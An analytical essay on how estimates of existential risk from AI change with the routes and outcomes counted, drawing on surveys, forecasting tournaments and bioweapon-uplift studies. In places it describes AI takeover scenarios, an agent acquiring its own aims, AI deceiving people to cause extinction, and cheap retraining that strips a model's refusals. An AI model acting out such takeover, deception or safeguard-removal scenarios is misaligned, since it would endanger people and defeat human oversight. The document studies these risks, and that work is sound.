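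Under this definition, it doesn't matter how long the terrorists wait. The attack counts if the panel agrees that they needed AI newer than any that existed in 2022. It doesn't count if a model from 2021 would have been good enough, or if only 70% of the panel thinks the group would have failed without newer AI. A nuclear war that started because AI threatened one side's submarines could also count, even if humans gave every order.

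The 80% threshold may favour direct routes. Researchers would easily agree that a takeover by superhuman AI could not have happened with the AI of 2022, but they would argue much longer about whether two nuclear powers would have gone to war anyway. If more than a fifth of the panel remained unconvinced, the war would not count, even if most members blamed AI. A forecaster who expects such disputes should give a lower probability than one who only asks whether AI would be a but-for cause.

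Rosenberg and colleagues used other causal clauses for shorter-term questions in the same project. One asked whether AI would change or heavily influence the result of a democratic election "autonomously and intentionally", which ruled out cases where humans had directed it. Another covered the most expensive cyberattacks and required only that at least half of them rely on AI, so hackers with an obedient model would count. (In a separate survey of long-term outcomes, they asked about misuse by name.)

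### When the AI has to fail

Another kind of clause specifies what went wrong with the AI. Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Their median estimate was 20% that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had done too little technical AI safety research. The median was 30% for the same outcome happening because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them "wanted/intended".

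Whether the question about intentions covers the terrorist case depends on who counts as having deployed the model. If it was the user, the attack seems to be excluded, because the AI did what the user wanted. If it was the company that released the model, the attack might count, because the company presumably did not intend it to design weapons for terrorists. Under the question about research, the attack counts if more technical safety research would have taught the model to refuse, even though the model was fully obedient. Bensinger defined this research as work on getting highly capable AI to produce reliably beneficial long-term outcomes.

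Respondents' comments show that they interpreted the questions differently. One gave 10% for research and 5% for intentions, reasoning that a massive research effort might solve coordination failures that could lead to nuclear war, climate change or lasting authoritarian rule. Another answered 50% for intentions but noted that the wording might cover futures in which nobody ever builds AI advanced enough to achieve the best outcomes. The same person would have answered about 15% on a narrower reading of the question.

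Bensinger's question about intentions had a median answer of 30%, while the earlier survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had a median of 10%, even though its definition was broader. The difference in wording can't explain this gap, because a narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that contains it. Part of the gap comes from who answered. At least five of Bensinger's respondents worked at MIRI, where the median for intentions was 70%, and only one respondent to the earlier survey gave MIRI as an affiliation. But the median was still 26% among Bensinger's respondents from other named organisations. Bensinger also suspected that the earlier survey's answer options made low answers look normal, since they included fourteen probabilities below 10% and only two above 90%.

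Metaculus questions have used both AI failure and plain causation by AI as criteria. One question in its 2019 series is whether a global catastrophe, if it occurs, will be due to "an artificial intelligence failure-mode". Forecasters put this at 27% at one point. An AI that designs a weapon on request has not failed in the ordinary sense, though its safeguards arguably have. The series also has questions about biological risks, and forecasters might count an attack with an AI-designed pathogen under those.

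Another question in the series is whether, "if an artificial intelligence catastrophe occurs", it will reduce the population by 95% or more. The Metaculus community forecast is 45%. The two questions' forecasts can be multiplied only if "failure-mode" and "artificial intelligence catastrophe" cover the same events. In that case, a global catastrophe has about a 12% chance of being both caused by AI and nearly fatal to humanity. If forecasters included terrorist attacks only in the second phrase, the 12% is not the probability of any single set of events.

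FRI's questions have also reached Metaculus. McCaslin and colleagues asked their interviewees about the human population falling below 5,000 with AI as "a proximate cause". The version that lbiii posted has a simpler title, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*, and a forecaster who reads only the title could easily include the terrorists. The community forecast has been 1% at some times and 2% at others. At one point the median among 44 forecasters was 1% but the mean was 19.1%, so a minority must have given very high answers. We can't tell from those numbers alone whether that minority thought takeover was more likely than the others did or counted more routes.

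### "Causing", without a mechanism

AI Impacts came closest to an experiment on how the question words the cause. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of three similar questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One group read about "future AI advances causing" that outcome, another read about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it, and the third read the first wording with a limit of 100 years.

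| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The terrorist attack fits the wording about advances, since an advance in AI made the weapon possible. It fits the wording about control less well, because the terrorists had perfect control of the model, although society failed to control who could use it. Anything caused by humans' inability to control AI is presumably also caused by AI advances, so the question about control should have received lower answers. It received higher ones, as it did in 2022, when the medians were also 5% and 10%. Given how many people answered in 2023 and how widely their answers varied, chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap between the means.

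The most likely explanation is that naming a mechanism makes a catastrophe easier to imagine. Respondents asked only about "AI advances" have to think of a route themselves, and those who can't may answer close to zero. Subtracting the narrower question's median from the broader one's to estimate misuse and war would give minus five percentage points. The survey therefore can't be used to split a broad figure into its parts, even though one question is broad and the other names a specific route. Grace and colleagues regard the answers as mostly consistent, which is fair for a rough estimate of how worried researchers are.

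Elsewhere, the survey did include a scenario very close to the invented attack. Respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, and 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The same share chose those answers for authoritarian rulers who use AI to control their populations. But as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, a respondent may have been concerned about a scenario because it seemed especially likely, especially disastrous, or both, so the 73% can't be converted into part of a doom figure.

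Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, van Erven criticised the survey's "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism". Van Erven also found it unclear what the imagined AI could do and when, and feared that such vague ideas drew attention away from urgent existing problems. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask, though not to the exclusion of everything else.

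Grace's reply gives a good reason to ask about extinction, but it doesn't answer the complaint about mechanisms. That complaint is less accurate for the wording about control, which names a broad mechanism. This was the only wording that named one, and it had the higher median, so naming mechanisms would not necessarily have made the results less alarming.

Leaving the mechanism open also has an advantage. The highest median in the survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett was for "other scenarios", so a question limited to a few named mechanisms would have missed what many specialists considered a substantial part of the risk. Asking first for the total risk and then for how it divides by route would meet both concerns. It would not resolve the objection of Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part. He told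 Scientific American that most people who answer such surveys probably don't do a careful risk analysis, and he wanted funding for research that does.

### Panels in 2025 and 2026

No survey or panel from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2020 exercise and asked experts to divide existential catastrophe by route. In the closest study, which MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises, 272 AI experts assessed 24 types of risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts judged that, on current trends, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years.

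In the full paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), five risks stayed above 10% even assuming people take pragmatic measures against them: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. The list includes misuse and power concentration by name or nearly so, which few doom figures do. But the threshold for "catastrophic" is much lower here than in the other surveys. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses could qualify, so a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody might count.

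The 24 percentages can't be added up to make a broad figure, either. The terrorist attack belongs under weapons and cyberattacks, but it also depends on an AI with dangerous capabilities. If a company had released the model too early to beat a rival, the attack would also fit the study's category of competitive dynamics, and a sum would count the same deaths three times.

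## How much does the figure change when more routes are counted?

Counting more routes can't lower a doom figure if the outcome stays the same, but how much it raises the figure varies from person to person. Where one person or group has given separate numbers for separate routes, the figure that counts more routes is roughly 1.3 to 4 times the narrower one. But people who add routes often also count more outcomes as doom, which can change the figure far more.

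Paul Christiano published a set of numbers in April 2023 that allows both comparisons. He gave a 22% probability to AI takeover, by which he meant a future governed by AI systems that don't share our values or care much about helping us. Of that, 15 points were for systems that humans build and 7 for even smarter systems that AI builds later. He also gave a 46% probability to humanity irreversibly ruining its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The 46% has three parts:

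| Part of the 46% | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% |

Going from 22% to 46% more than doubles the figure, but it adds outcomes as well as routes. The last 15 percentage points include people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments, and most people could live through any of these. Treating takeover as one route to a single outcome, "a ruined future", would require counting every takeover as ruin, even though Christiano thinks that some would leave people alive and might not be terrible.

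A death toll is an easier outcome to hold fixed while counting more routes. Christiano put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 11% through takeover and 20% by all routes, so counting the other routes multiplies the figure by about 1.8. The 2020 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett implies a similar factor of 2, because its median share for misalignment was 50%. The 1.8 may be slightly too high, because some of the extra deaths come from rapid change after AI arrives, which Christiano wouldn't count as deaths "from AI".

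None of these numbers is precise. Christiano wrote that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. He also told a commenter that he had been imprecise in reaching the 46%, because he treated the death of most humans as about as likely as extinction. But if half of humanity died in a war and the survivors rebuilt, the future would not be irreversibly ruined. Another commenter, whose own figure for a ruined future was 80–90%, had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%. Much of the disagreement this commenter perceived was a difference in scope.

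### One outcome, several routes

The largest ratio comes from a blogger who gives 2.6% for misaligned AI and 8% for people using AI. Max Harms, an alignment researcher who wrote a reply, identifies the blogger as Bentham's Bulldog. The two figures add up to 10.6%, about four times the figure for misaligned AI alone. The 2.6% and the 8% are for nearly the same outcome, but the 8% covers only "the near future" and the 2.6% has no date, so the ratio could be higher over a longer period.

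Andrew Critch's 2024 estimates are much larger, and all of them are for extinction. He gave a 35% probability to humanity losing control of one of the first AI systems with general, human-level abilities and dying out as a result. He gave another 50% to extinction through the gradual replacement of the human economy by one that serves machines. Counting both routes gives 85%, which is 2.4 times the figure for loss of control alone. He expected most of the first risk to come before 2030 and most of the second between 2030 and 2040. These dates are for when extinction becomes inevitable, which could be years before the last people die.

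In the 2023 follow-up to the forecasting tournament, Rosenberg and colleagues asked the eleven concerned and eleven sceptical participants to break down the risk of extinction by 2100 according to who, if anyone, intended it. The table gives each group's medians.

| How AI leads to extinction by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| Neither AI nor humans intend it | 3% | 0.01% |
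| Humans intentionally use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Sum of the medians | 15.5% | 0.06% |

If the narrow figure is extinction that AI intends, the other two rows multiply it by about 1.3 for the concerned group and 3 for the sceptics. (Rounding matters here. Rosenberg and colleagues also print the ratio between the groups' medians, which implies that the sceptics' 0.02% was really 0.015%. That makes their factor about 3.5.)

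However, these rows don't match the usual routes. In one example of unintended extinction, profit-maximising AI systems release enough carbon dioxide to make most of the Earth uninhabitable. Many people would call those systems misaligned and include them in a narrow figure. If the whole unintended row counts as misalignment, adding human misuse raises the concerned group's figure only from 15% to 15.5%, while the sceptics' figure still doubles. A war that AI makes more destructive also seems to belong in the unintended row, unless someone fighting it is trying to wipe out humanity. So the row may combine a route that narrow figures include with one that they leave out.

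| Estimate | Outcome | Narrow | Broad | Ratio | Risk from other routes if the narrow one doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentham's Bulldog | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2.6% | 10.6% | 4.1 | 8% |
| Christiano | Most humans dead within ten years of powerful AI | 11% | 20% | 1.8 | 10% |
| Critch | Extinction | 35% | 85% | 2.4 | 77% |
| Concerned group | Extinction by 2100 | 12% | 15.5% | 1.3 | 4% |
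| Sceptical group | Extinction by 2100 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 3 | 0.04% |

The last column helps to explain the ratios. If *n* is the narrow figure and *r* is the chance that another route leads to catastrophe when the narrow one doesn't, the broad figure is *n* + (1 − *n*) × *r*. Even a modest *r* can make the broad figure several times *n* when *n* is small, but the same *r* adds less when *n* is large, because the narrow route alone already leads to catastrophe in more cases.

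Bentham's Bulldog and Christiano have similar values of *r*, 8% and 10%, but their ratios are 4.1 and 1.8 because Christiano starts from a higher narrow figure. Bentham's Bulldog also points out that someone who gave 90% to each of the five steps toward a misaligned catastrophe would arrive at 59%. With the same *r* of 8%, that person's broad figure would be only about 62%. Critch is the exception among those with high narrow figures. His ratio is still 2.4 because he thinks the other route is more dangerous than losing control of an early system.

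A large ratio can also reflect a small absolute change. Adding routes triples the sceptics' figure, but only from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,700. Critch's figure grows by a smaller ratio, but the increase is 50 percentage points.

### When the outcome widens too

The follow-up also asked about outcomes short of extinction, and including these changes the figure far more than counting the extra routes does. In one, AI or people using it reduce the population to less than half of its 2023 level. In two others, at least half of humanity survives but well-being is very low, meaning that the median country scores below 4 in a survey where people rate their own lives from 0 to 10. The median country in 2020–2022 was Bolivia, which scored about 5.7.

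| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, all three rows above | 15.5% | 0.06% |
| Population below half of its 2023 level | 5% | 1% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because humans use AI to do harm | 2% | 4% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because of AI without intentional human direction | 1% | 2.5% |
| Any of these, asked as a single question | 35% | 7.6% |

The sceptics' figure rises from 0.06% for extinction to 7.6% for any of these outcomes, a factor of more than 100. The concerned group's figure only a little more than doubles. The gap between the groups therefore shrinks from about 260-fold for extinction to less than fivefold for the wider set of outcomes.

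However, treating the 7.6% as a broad doom figure is hard to justify, because the wording on well-being doesn't require the misery to be permanent. A global surveillance state could meet the condition and then collapse a few years later, which would be horrific but not an existential catastrophe.

The choice of outcome also affects which routes look important. Deliberate human misuse makes up about 3% of the concerned group's extinction risk, but two thirds of the probability they gave to very low well-being. Someone who wants to keep the population under permanent surveillance needs people to survive, so it makes sense that misuse would matter more for low well-being than for extinction.

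A still lower threshold changes the routes again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about AI killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% probability of this happening by 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Deliberate weaponisation ranked lower, about level with transport accidents. The ranking is useful for preparing for large AI accidents, but it is weak evidence about which route is most likely to end in extinction, because it is much harder to see how a failure such as a faulty power grid would kill everyone than how it would kill 50 people.

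Informal estimates often change the route and the outcome together. One participant in an online debate about gradual disempowerment gave about 10% to a direct takeover by scheming AI, after precautions, and about 40% to "something in the ballpark of" gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy. Part of this fourfold difference may come from counting a broader set of outcomes, because a country can lose its democracy and later regain it, and a doom figure would normally exclude such futures.

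### Why the routes can't simply be added

Adding up the probabilities of the routes gives the right total only if no future involves more than one route. For example, say misaligned AI takes over in 20 of 100 equally likely futures, and people misuse AI to cause a catastrophe in 15. Both happen in 5 of the 100, where an extremist releases an AI agent with orders to bring down governments, and the agent then develops aims of its own and seizes control. The sum of 35 counts those 5 futures twice, so the correct total is 30. In symbols, P(takeover or misuse) = P(takeover) + P(misuse) − P(both).

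With three routes, the correction needs another step. Suppose an AI-fuelled war ruins 10 of the 100 futures. Two of these also involve takeover, 3 also involve misuse, and 1 involves all three routes. The counts for the three routes add up to 45, and subtracting the overlaps between pairs (5, 2 and 3) leaves 35. The future with all three routes was counted three times and then subtracted three times, so it has to be added back, which brings the total to 36. Mathematicians call this method inclusion-exclusion.

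If someone gives a probability for each route but no total, the total must lie between the largest of those probabilities and their sum. For Bentham's Bulldog, the limits are 8% and 10.6%, so even complete overlap between the routes would make little difference. For someone who gave 50% to takeover and 40% to misuse, the total could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

One route can also prevent another. If an engineered pandemic kills everyone in 2035, no one is left for AI to overpower in 2045. Suppose the pandemic has a 10% chance of happening, and takeover has a 20% chance if humanity is still around. Out of 100 possible futures, the pandemic kills everyone in 10, and takeover happens in 20% of the remaining 90, which is 18. The total is 28%, which is less than the 30% you get by adding the two chances.

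If takeover comes first, the total is still 28%, but takeover now ends 20 futures and the pandemic ends 8, which is 10% of the remaining 80. Two people could therefore agree on how dangerous each route is and still give takeover different shares, because they expect the dangers in a different order. A statement such as "18% from takeover" could mean the chance that takeover happens before any other danger, or the chance that it would happen if no other danger came first. In this example, the chance in the second sense is 20%.

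The 28% is also correct only if the two dangers are independent. In a future where developers carelessly release a model that can design pathogens, developers may also be careless about alignment. Suppose half of the 100 futures are careless, with an 18% chance of the pandemic and a 36% chance of takeover, and the other half are careful, with chances of 2% and 4%. The averages are still 10% and 20%, but the total falls to about 27% because the dangers are concentrated in the same futures.

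Other routes tend to exclude each other. AI takeover requires systems that don't obey people, and a dictator could not rely on such systems. Suppose alignment fails in 30% of futures and half of those end in takeover, while a tenth of the futures where it succeeds end in a permanent dictatorship. Takeover then contributes 15% and dictatorship 7%, for a total of 22%. If better research reduced the failures to 10% of futures, takeover would fall to 5% but dictatorship would rise to 9%. A figure that counts only takeover would fall by 10 points, while one that counts both routes would fall by only 8.

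Critch avoided double counting by assigning each extinction scenario to one main cause. A reader had asked how separate his two dangers were, since losing control of AI could also lead to an economy that no longer supports people. Critch replied that such a case belongs entirely to the 35% for loss of control. He would call the loss of control the main cause because people could no longer prevent extinction after that point. The 50% covers only futures where humanity avoids an early loss of control and dies out anyway, which is why he called it "additional".

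Critch's rule makes the sum valid, but it also makes the 50% easy to misread, because it is a share of all futures and not only of those in which humanity survives the early loss of control. By his estimates, humanity survives that danger in 65 of 100 futures and dies out later in 50 of those 65. The probability of extinction for those who survive it is therefore 50/65, or about 77%.

A danger's share of the total can also be very different from how much removing that danger would reduce the risk. Suppose a new technique prevented every early loss of control, which accounts for 35 points of the 85% risk of extinction. The futures it saved would then face the second danger. If that danger were as deadly for them as for the others, the total would be 77%, a reduction of only 8 points rather than 35. Removing only the second danger would reduce the total to 35%. Critch doesn't make this calculation,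 and the futures saved from the first danger might be safer or more dangerous than the rest.

Another way to avoid double counting is to divide the possible futures into separate branches before estimating any risk. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, describes a 2026 online tool that does this. Users choose an outcome and a time limit, then say how likely each branch is and how likely the outcome would be in that branch. For two branches, A and not-A, the rule is:

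P(outcome) = P(A) × P(outcome if A) + P(not-A) × P(outcome if not-A)

Suppose a user gives a 60% chance to a world where most of the danger comes from a single AI and a 40% chance to one where it comes from several. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% in the first world and 10% in the second, the total risk is 12% + 4% = 16%. Adding the 20% and 10% would give 30%, which is wrong because only one of those worlds can exist.

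The exercise can also reveal routes people have overlooked. Herrington reports that the group behind the tool had thought little about powerful, otherwise aligned AI systems making catastrophic mistakes. They noticed this possibility when they divided futures by whether the AI expects the danger, and they came to consider it significantly more likely.

The tool's standard branches don't separate takeover from misuse, war or power concentration. They sort outcomes by whether AI makes the danger worse, whether one system or several cause most of it, and whether a single dangerous system understands and expects what it is causing. An obedient AI that helps an extremist spread a virus could end up in the same branch as one that kills people for its own ends. The total would be consistent, but nobody could get a narrow figure from it. The tool also includes sets of numbers for well-known people,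 but these can't supply a narrow figure either, because an AI generated them from public statements and the people haven't endorsed them.

### Why group medians don't add up

When estimates come from a group, the medians for separate routes needn't add up to the median total, a problem that also affected the 2020 survey. Suppose three people each put the total risk of catastrophe at 14%. One gives 12% to takeover, another gives 12% to misuse, and the third gives 12% to war, and each gives 1% to each of the other two routes. The median for every route is 1%, so the medians add up to 3%, although the median total is 14%.

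The 2023 follow-up found something similar. The concerned group's separate medians for the six bad outcomes add up to 23.5%, but their median was 35% when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about any of the six happening before 2100. For the sceptics, the sum and the direct answer were almost identical, at about 7.6%. Adding medians can give too low a total when people disagree about which dangers are most likely, and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that people within each group did disagree about this.

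The ratios of 1.3 and 3 for those groups are therefore rough. Calculating each person's ratio and taking the median would be better, but the published table gives only group medians for each route.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Most of these estimates are now old. Christiano and the two forecasting groups gave theirs within about two months of GPT-4's release in March 2023, and Critch gave his in 2024. The sceptics' numbers may be the most out of date. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, and *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) reports that superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Robins also reports that in 2026 the median superforecaster put the chance of AI killing at least 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2.4%, higher than in earlier rounds of the same survey.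 The closest question in 2023 was about the population falling below half its 2023 level, and the sceptics' median was 1%. The thresholds are too different to measure the change, but the 0.06% figure for extinction may no longer represent what such forecasters think.

Robins's own estimate is one of the few recent ones that a reader can divide by route. It uses a list of eleven claims that people make against AI doom, which the podcaster Liron Shapira calls the "Doom Train". Robins gives most of them a probability and combines these into an "inside view" of 42.2%, meaning an estimate based only on the arguments themselves. The misalignment path requires all of the following:

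| Step on the misalignment path | Probability |
|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence comes soon | 95% |
| AI can go far beyond human intelligence | 99% |
| AI can be a physical threat | 99% |
| Intelligence doesn't bring moral goodness | 85% |
| AI tries to conquer the universe | 75% |
| People don't find a way to align superintelligence | 80% |
| People fail to identify and stop the misaligned AI | 70% |
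| The AI doesn't spare humanity | 99% |

The product is about 33%. Robins doesn't publish this subtotal, but the remaining 9 points seem to come from futures where AI doesn't try to seize control and things go wrong anyway. Robins gives only an 80% chance that solving alignment would lead to peace, which leaves 20% for disasters such as war or oppression. On this reading, counting the other routes multiplies the 33% figure by about 1.3, the same ratio as for the concerned group in 2023. It is less clear than in that study which outcome the figure measures, because Robins discusses defining doom as extinction alone or also including a stable dictatorship, and doesn't choose between these definitions for the calculation.

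The 17.42% in the title is an average that gives 40% weight to the inside view and 60% to the superforecasters' median of 0.88% for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The two estimates measure different outcomes, since a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity need not be doom, and a permanent dictatorship might be doom but kill far fewer people. The mismatch hardly matters here because replacing the 0.88% with zero would still give 16.9%.

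Adding routes to the misalignment path raised Robins's inside view by less than a third. Changing how much to trust other people had a much bigger effect on the overall figure. A year earlier, Robins had an inside view of 37.5% but an overall figure of 3.38%, after large reductions for the views of superforecasters, AI developers and officials, and for humanity's record of surviving predictions of its end. The overall figure then rose fivefold, mainly because Robins decided that most of those reductions had been mistakes.

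Other recent figures cover several routes but don't give a breakdown. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who previously led a team at Anthropic, put the probability of doom by 2100 at 70–80%. He defined doom as the destruction of much of what humanity values. Duvenaud argues that people could lose control of the future even if AI systems faithfully follow their operators' goals, so his figure covers more than misaligned takeover. It doesn't separate out the probability of doom that would remain if alignment were certain to succeed, which is needed to isolate the effect of the other routes.

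In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question didn't mention AI. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another respondent thought most of the risk came from the later effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Their answers can't be converted into a narrow figure, even approximately.

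In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI-related catastrophe and about catastrophe from any cause, the widest possible scope. Both questions defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Assuming that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the experts' median forecast was a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. The Institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk from each expert's own answers, rather than from the two medians, and the median share was 67%.

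These numbers limit how much counting more routes could raise the AI figure, because it cannot exceed the figure for all causes. For an expert who attributes 67% of the risk to AI, counting more routes could multiply the AI figure by at most 1.5, and only if asteroids and natural pandemics were included. If AI progresses slowly and remains just a capable assistant, the median share attributed to AI is about 30%, so the limit rises to a factor of about 3.3. The AI figure in that scenario is only 2%.

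The limit doesn't show which routes the experts had already included. The Institute describes the catastrophe both as "AI-related" and as one "directly caused by AI", and a war that AI made more likely fits the first description better than the second. The experts' written reasons suggest that they counted different routes. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming so involved in every kind of catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it. Their AI figure would be close to the total however the question divided the routes. Those who gave AI a lower share treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

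## Should catastrophes that people cause with AI count?

In misuse and AI-fuelled war, people make the decisive choices. A terrorist might release a virus or a president might order a strike, with AI making the act easier, more tempting or more destructive. Some people leave both routes out of their doom figures because humans are to blame, while others count them because the catastrophe would not have happened without AI. There is much more evidence about misuse than about war, but most of the misuse evidence concerns disasters far smaller than doom.

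### How AI could help someone cause a catastrophe

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, was unusually capable for a group that wanted to end the world, but its attacks killed only dozens. In *ASI existential risk*, a talk for the Astera Institute, Michael Nielsen (2025) reports that by the mid-1990s the cult had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific expertise, and that police raids found enough nerve agent to kill over four million people.

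AI could help such a group by explaining published research, suggesting why an experiment had failed, or designing something that no scientist has made before. Beginners would probably gain most from the explanations, and trained biologists from the design work. If AI could also run laboratory equipment, the group would need fewer skilled members, and so fewer people who might change their minds and go to the police.

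AI companies train their models to refuse such requests, but Nielsen doubts that refusals can protect the world for long. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining an openly available model for a few hundred dollars made it give far more help with pandemic agents. Armed forces and developers of gene therapies also have reasons to want models with fewer restrictions. In a later talk, *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen compares aligning AI to making matches safe. Societies limit the damage from fire with better building materials, alarms and inspections rather than by trying to make matches harmless.

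### How much risk does misuse add?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that gives the most direct estimate. The Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if AI reached certain abilities and if companies and governments took certain precautions.

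| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their models' weights private and stop users from getting around the models' refusals, and the law would require firms that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. With all these measures in place, the risk returned close to its original level.

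The chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is about 3% at 0.3% a year and about 14% at 1.5% a year. Neither is a doom figure, because an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be much smaller than Covid-19. Turning the 14% into a doom figure requires the chance that such an epidemic would go on to destroy humanity or its prospects, which the Forecasting Research Institute didn't ask for. If that chance were one in a hundred, the 14% would add only 0.14 percentage points to a doom figure. According to the Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament thought biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

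The condition for the 1.5% has already been met. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. If the experts' answers are taken literally, the risk is now about 1.5% a year unless precautions have improved. Forecasters don't seem to have reacted that strongly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a later survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Their median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question also covered outbreaks with fewer deaths but over $1 trillion in damage. The two groups were different, so the comparison is rough, but people may react more to an imagined test result than to a real one.

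The later survey was about a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the three core tasks. In fact, 6.6% of the internet group (about five people) and 5.2% of the AI group (about four) completed them.

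The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI, but it still made some forecasters less worried. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that AI raised the success rate fivefold, from 5% to 25%, their estimate would only roughly double, to 0.7%. This makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several things an attacker needs. Their definition of a human-caused outbreak also included accidental leaks, so part of the risk they estimated isn't misuse.

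Other tests have found that AI helps more. In a 2026 study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, beginners with language models were about four times as accurate on biology questions as beginners without them, and did better than experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The same year, Anthropic tested 33 biologists with doctorates. Their plans for a biological catastrophe scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although even the best plans were not fully workable. By contrast, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found in December 2024 that no study comparing AI with ordinary internet access had shown a significant increase in risk.

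Answering questions and writing plans are different from working in a laboratory. Many biologists think that beginners fail there because they lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on this barrier and may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the difficult chemistry needed to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes overcome the barrier, but making an explosive is not the same as growing a virus. The trial is better evidence about typical beginners than about the rare person who would spend years on an attack, and it can't show how much today's stronger models would help. No one appears to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists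 in the laboratory, although they would need the least help to become dangerous.

### Could any of this end in extinction?

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tried to answer this in a May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team hypothesised that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample in three areas.

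- Nuclear weapons: they found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. Even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter.
- Pathogens: they could not rule extinction out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens might kill almost everyone it reached, but someone or something would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.
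- Climate: ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places. However, a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if someone could produce them without being caught.

RAND's researchers call the climate scenario a true extinction threat. But they also found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in that scenario, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Anyone who counts this scenario toward a doom figure would have to explain what AI adds to an ordinary, very large chemical plot.

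The team concluded that in all three areas extinction was plausible only if an actor deliberately sought it. To succeed, an AI would need that goal, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and a way to keep running after its maintainers had died. A human group could supply the goal, but the last survivors would still be difficult to reach.

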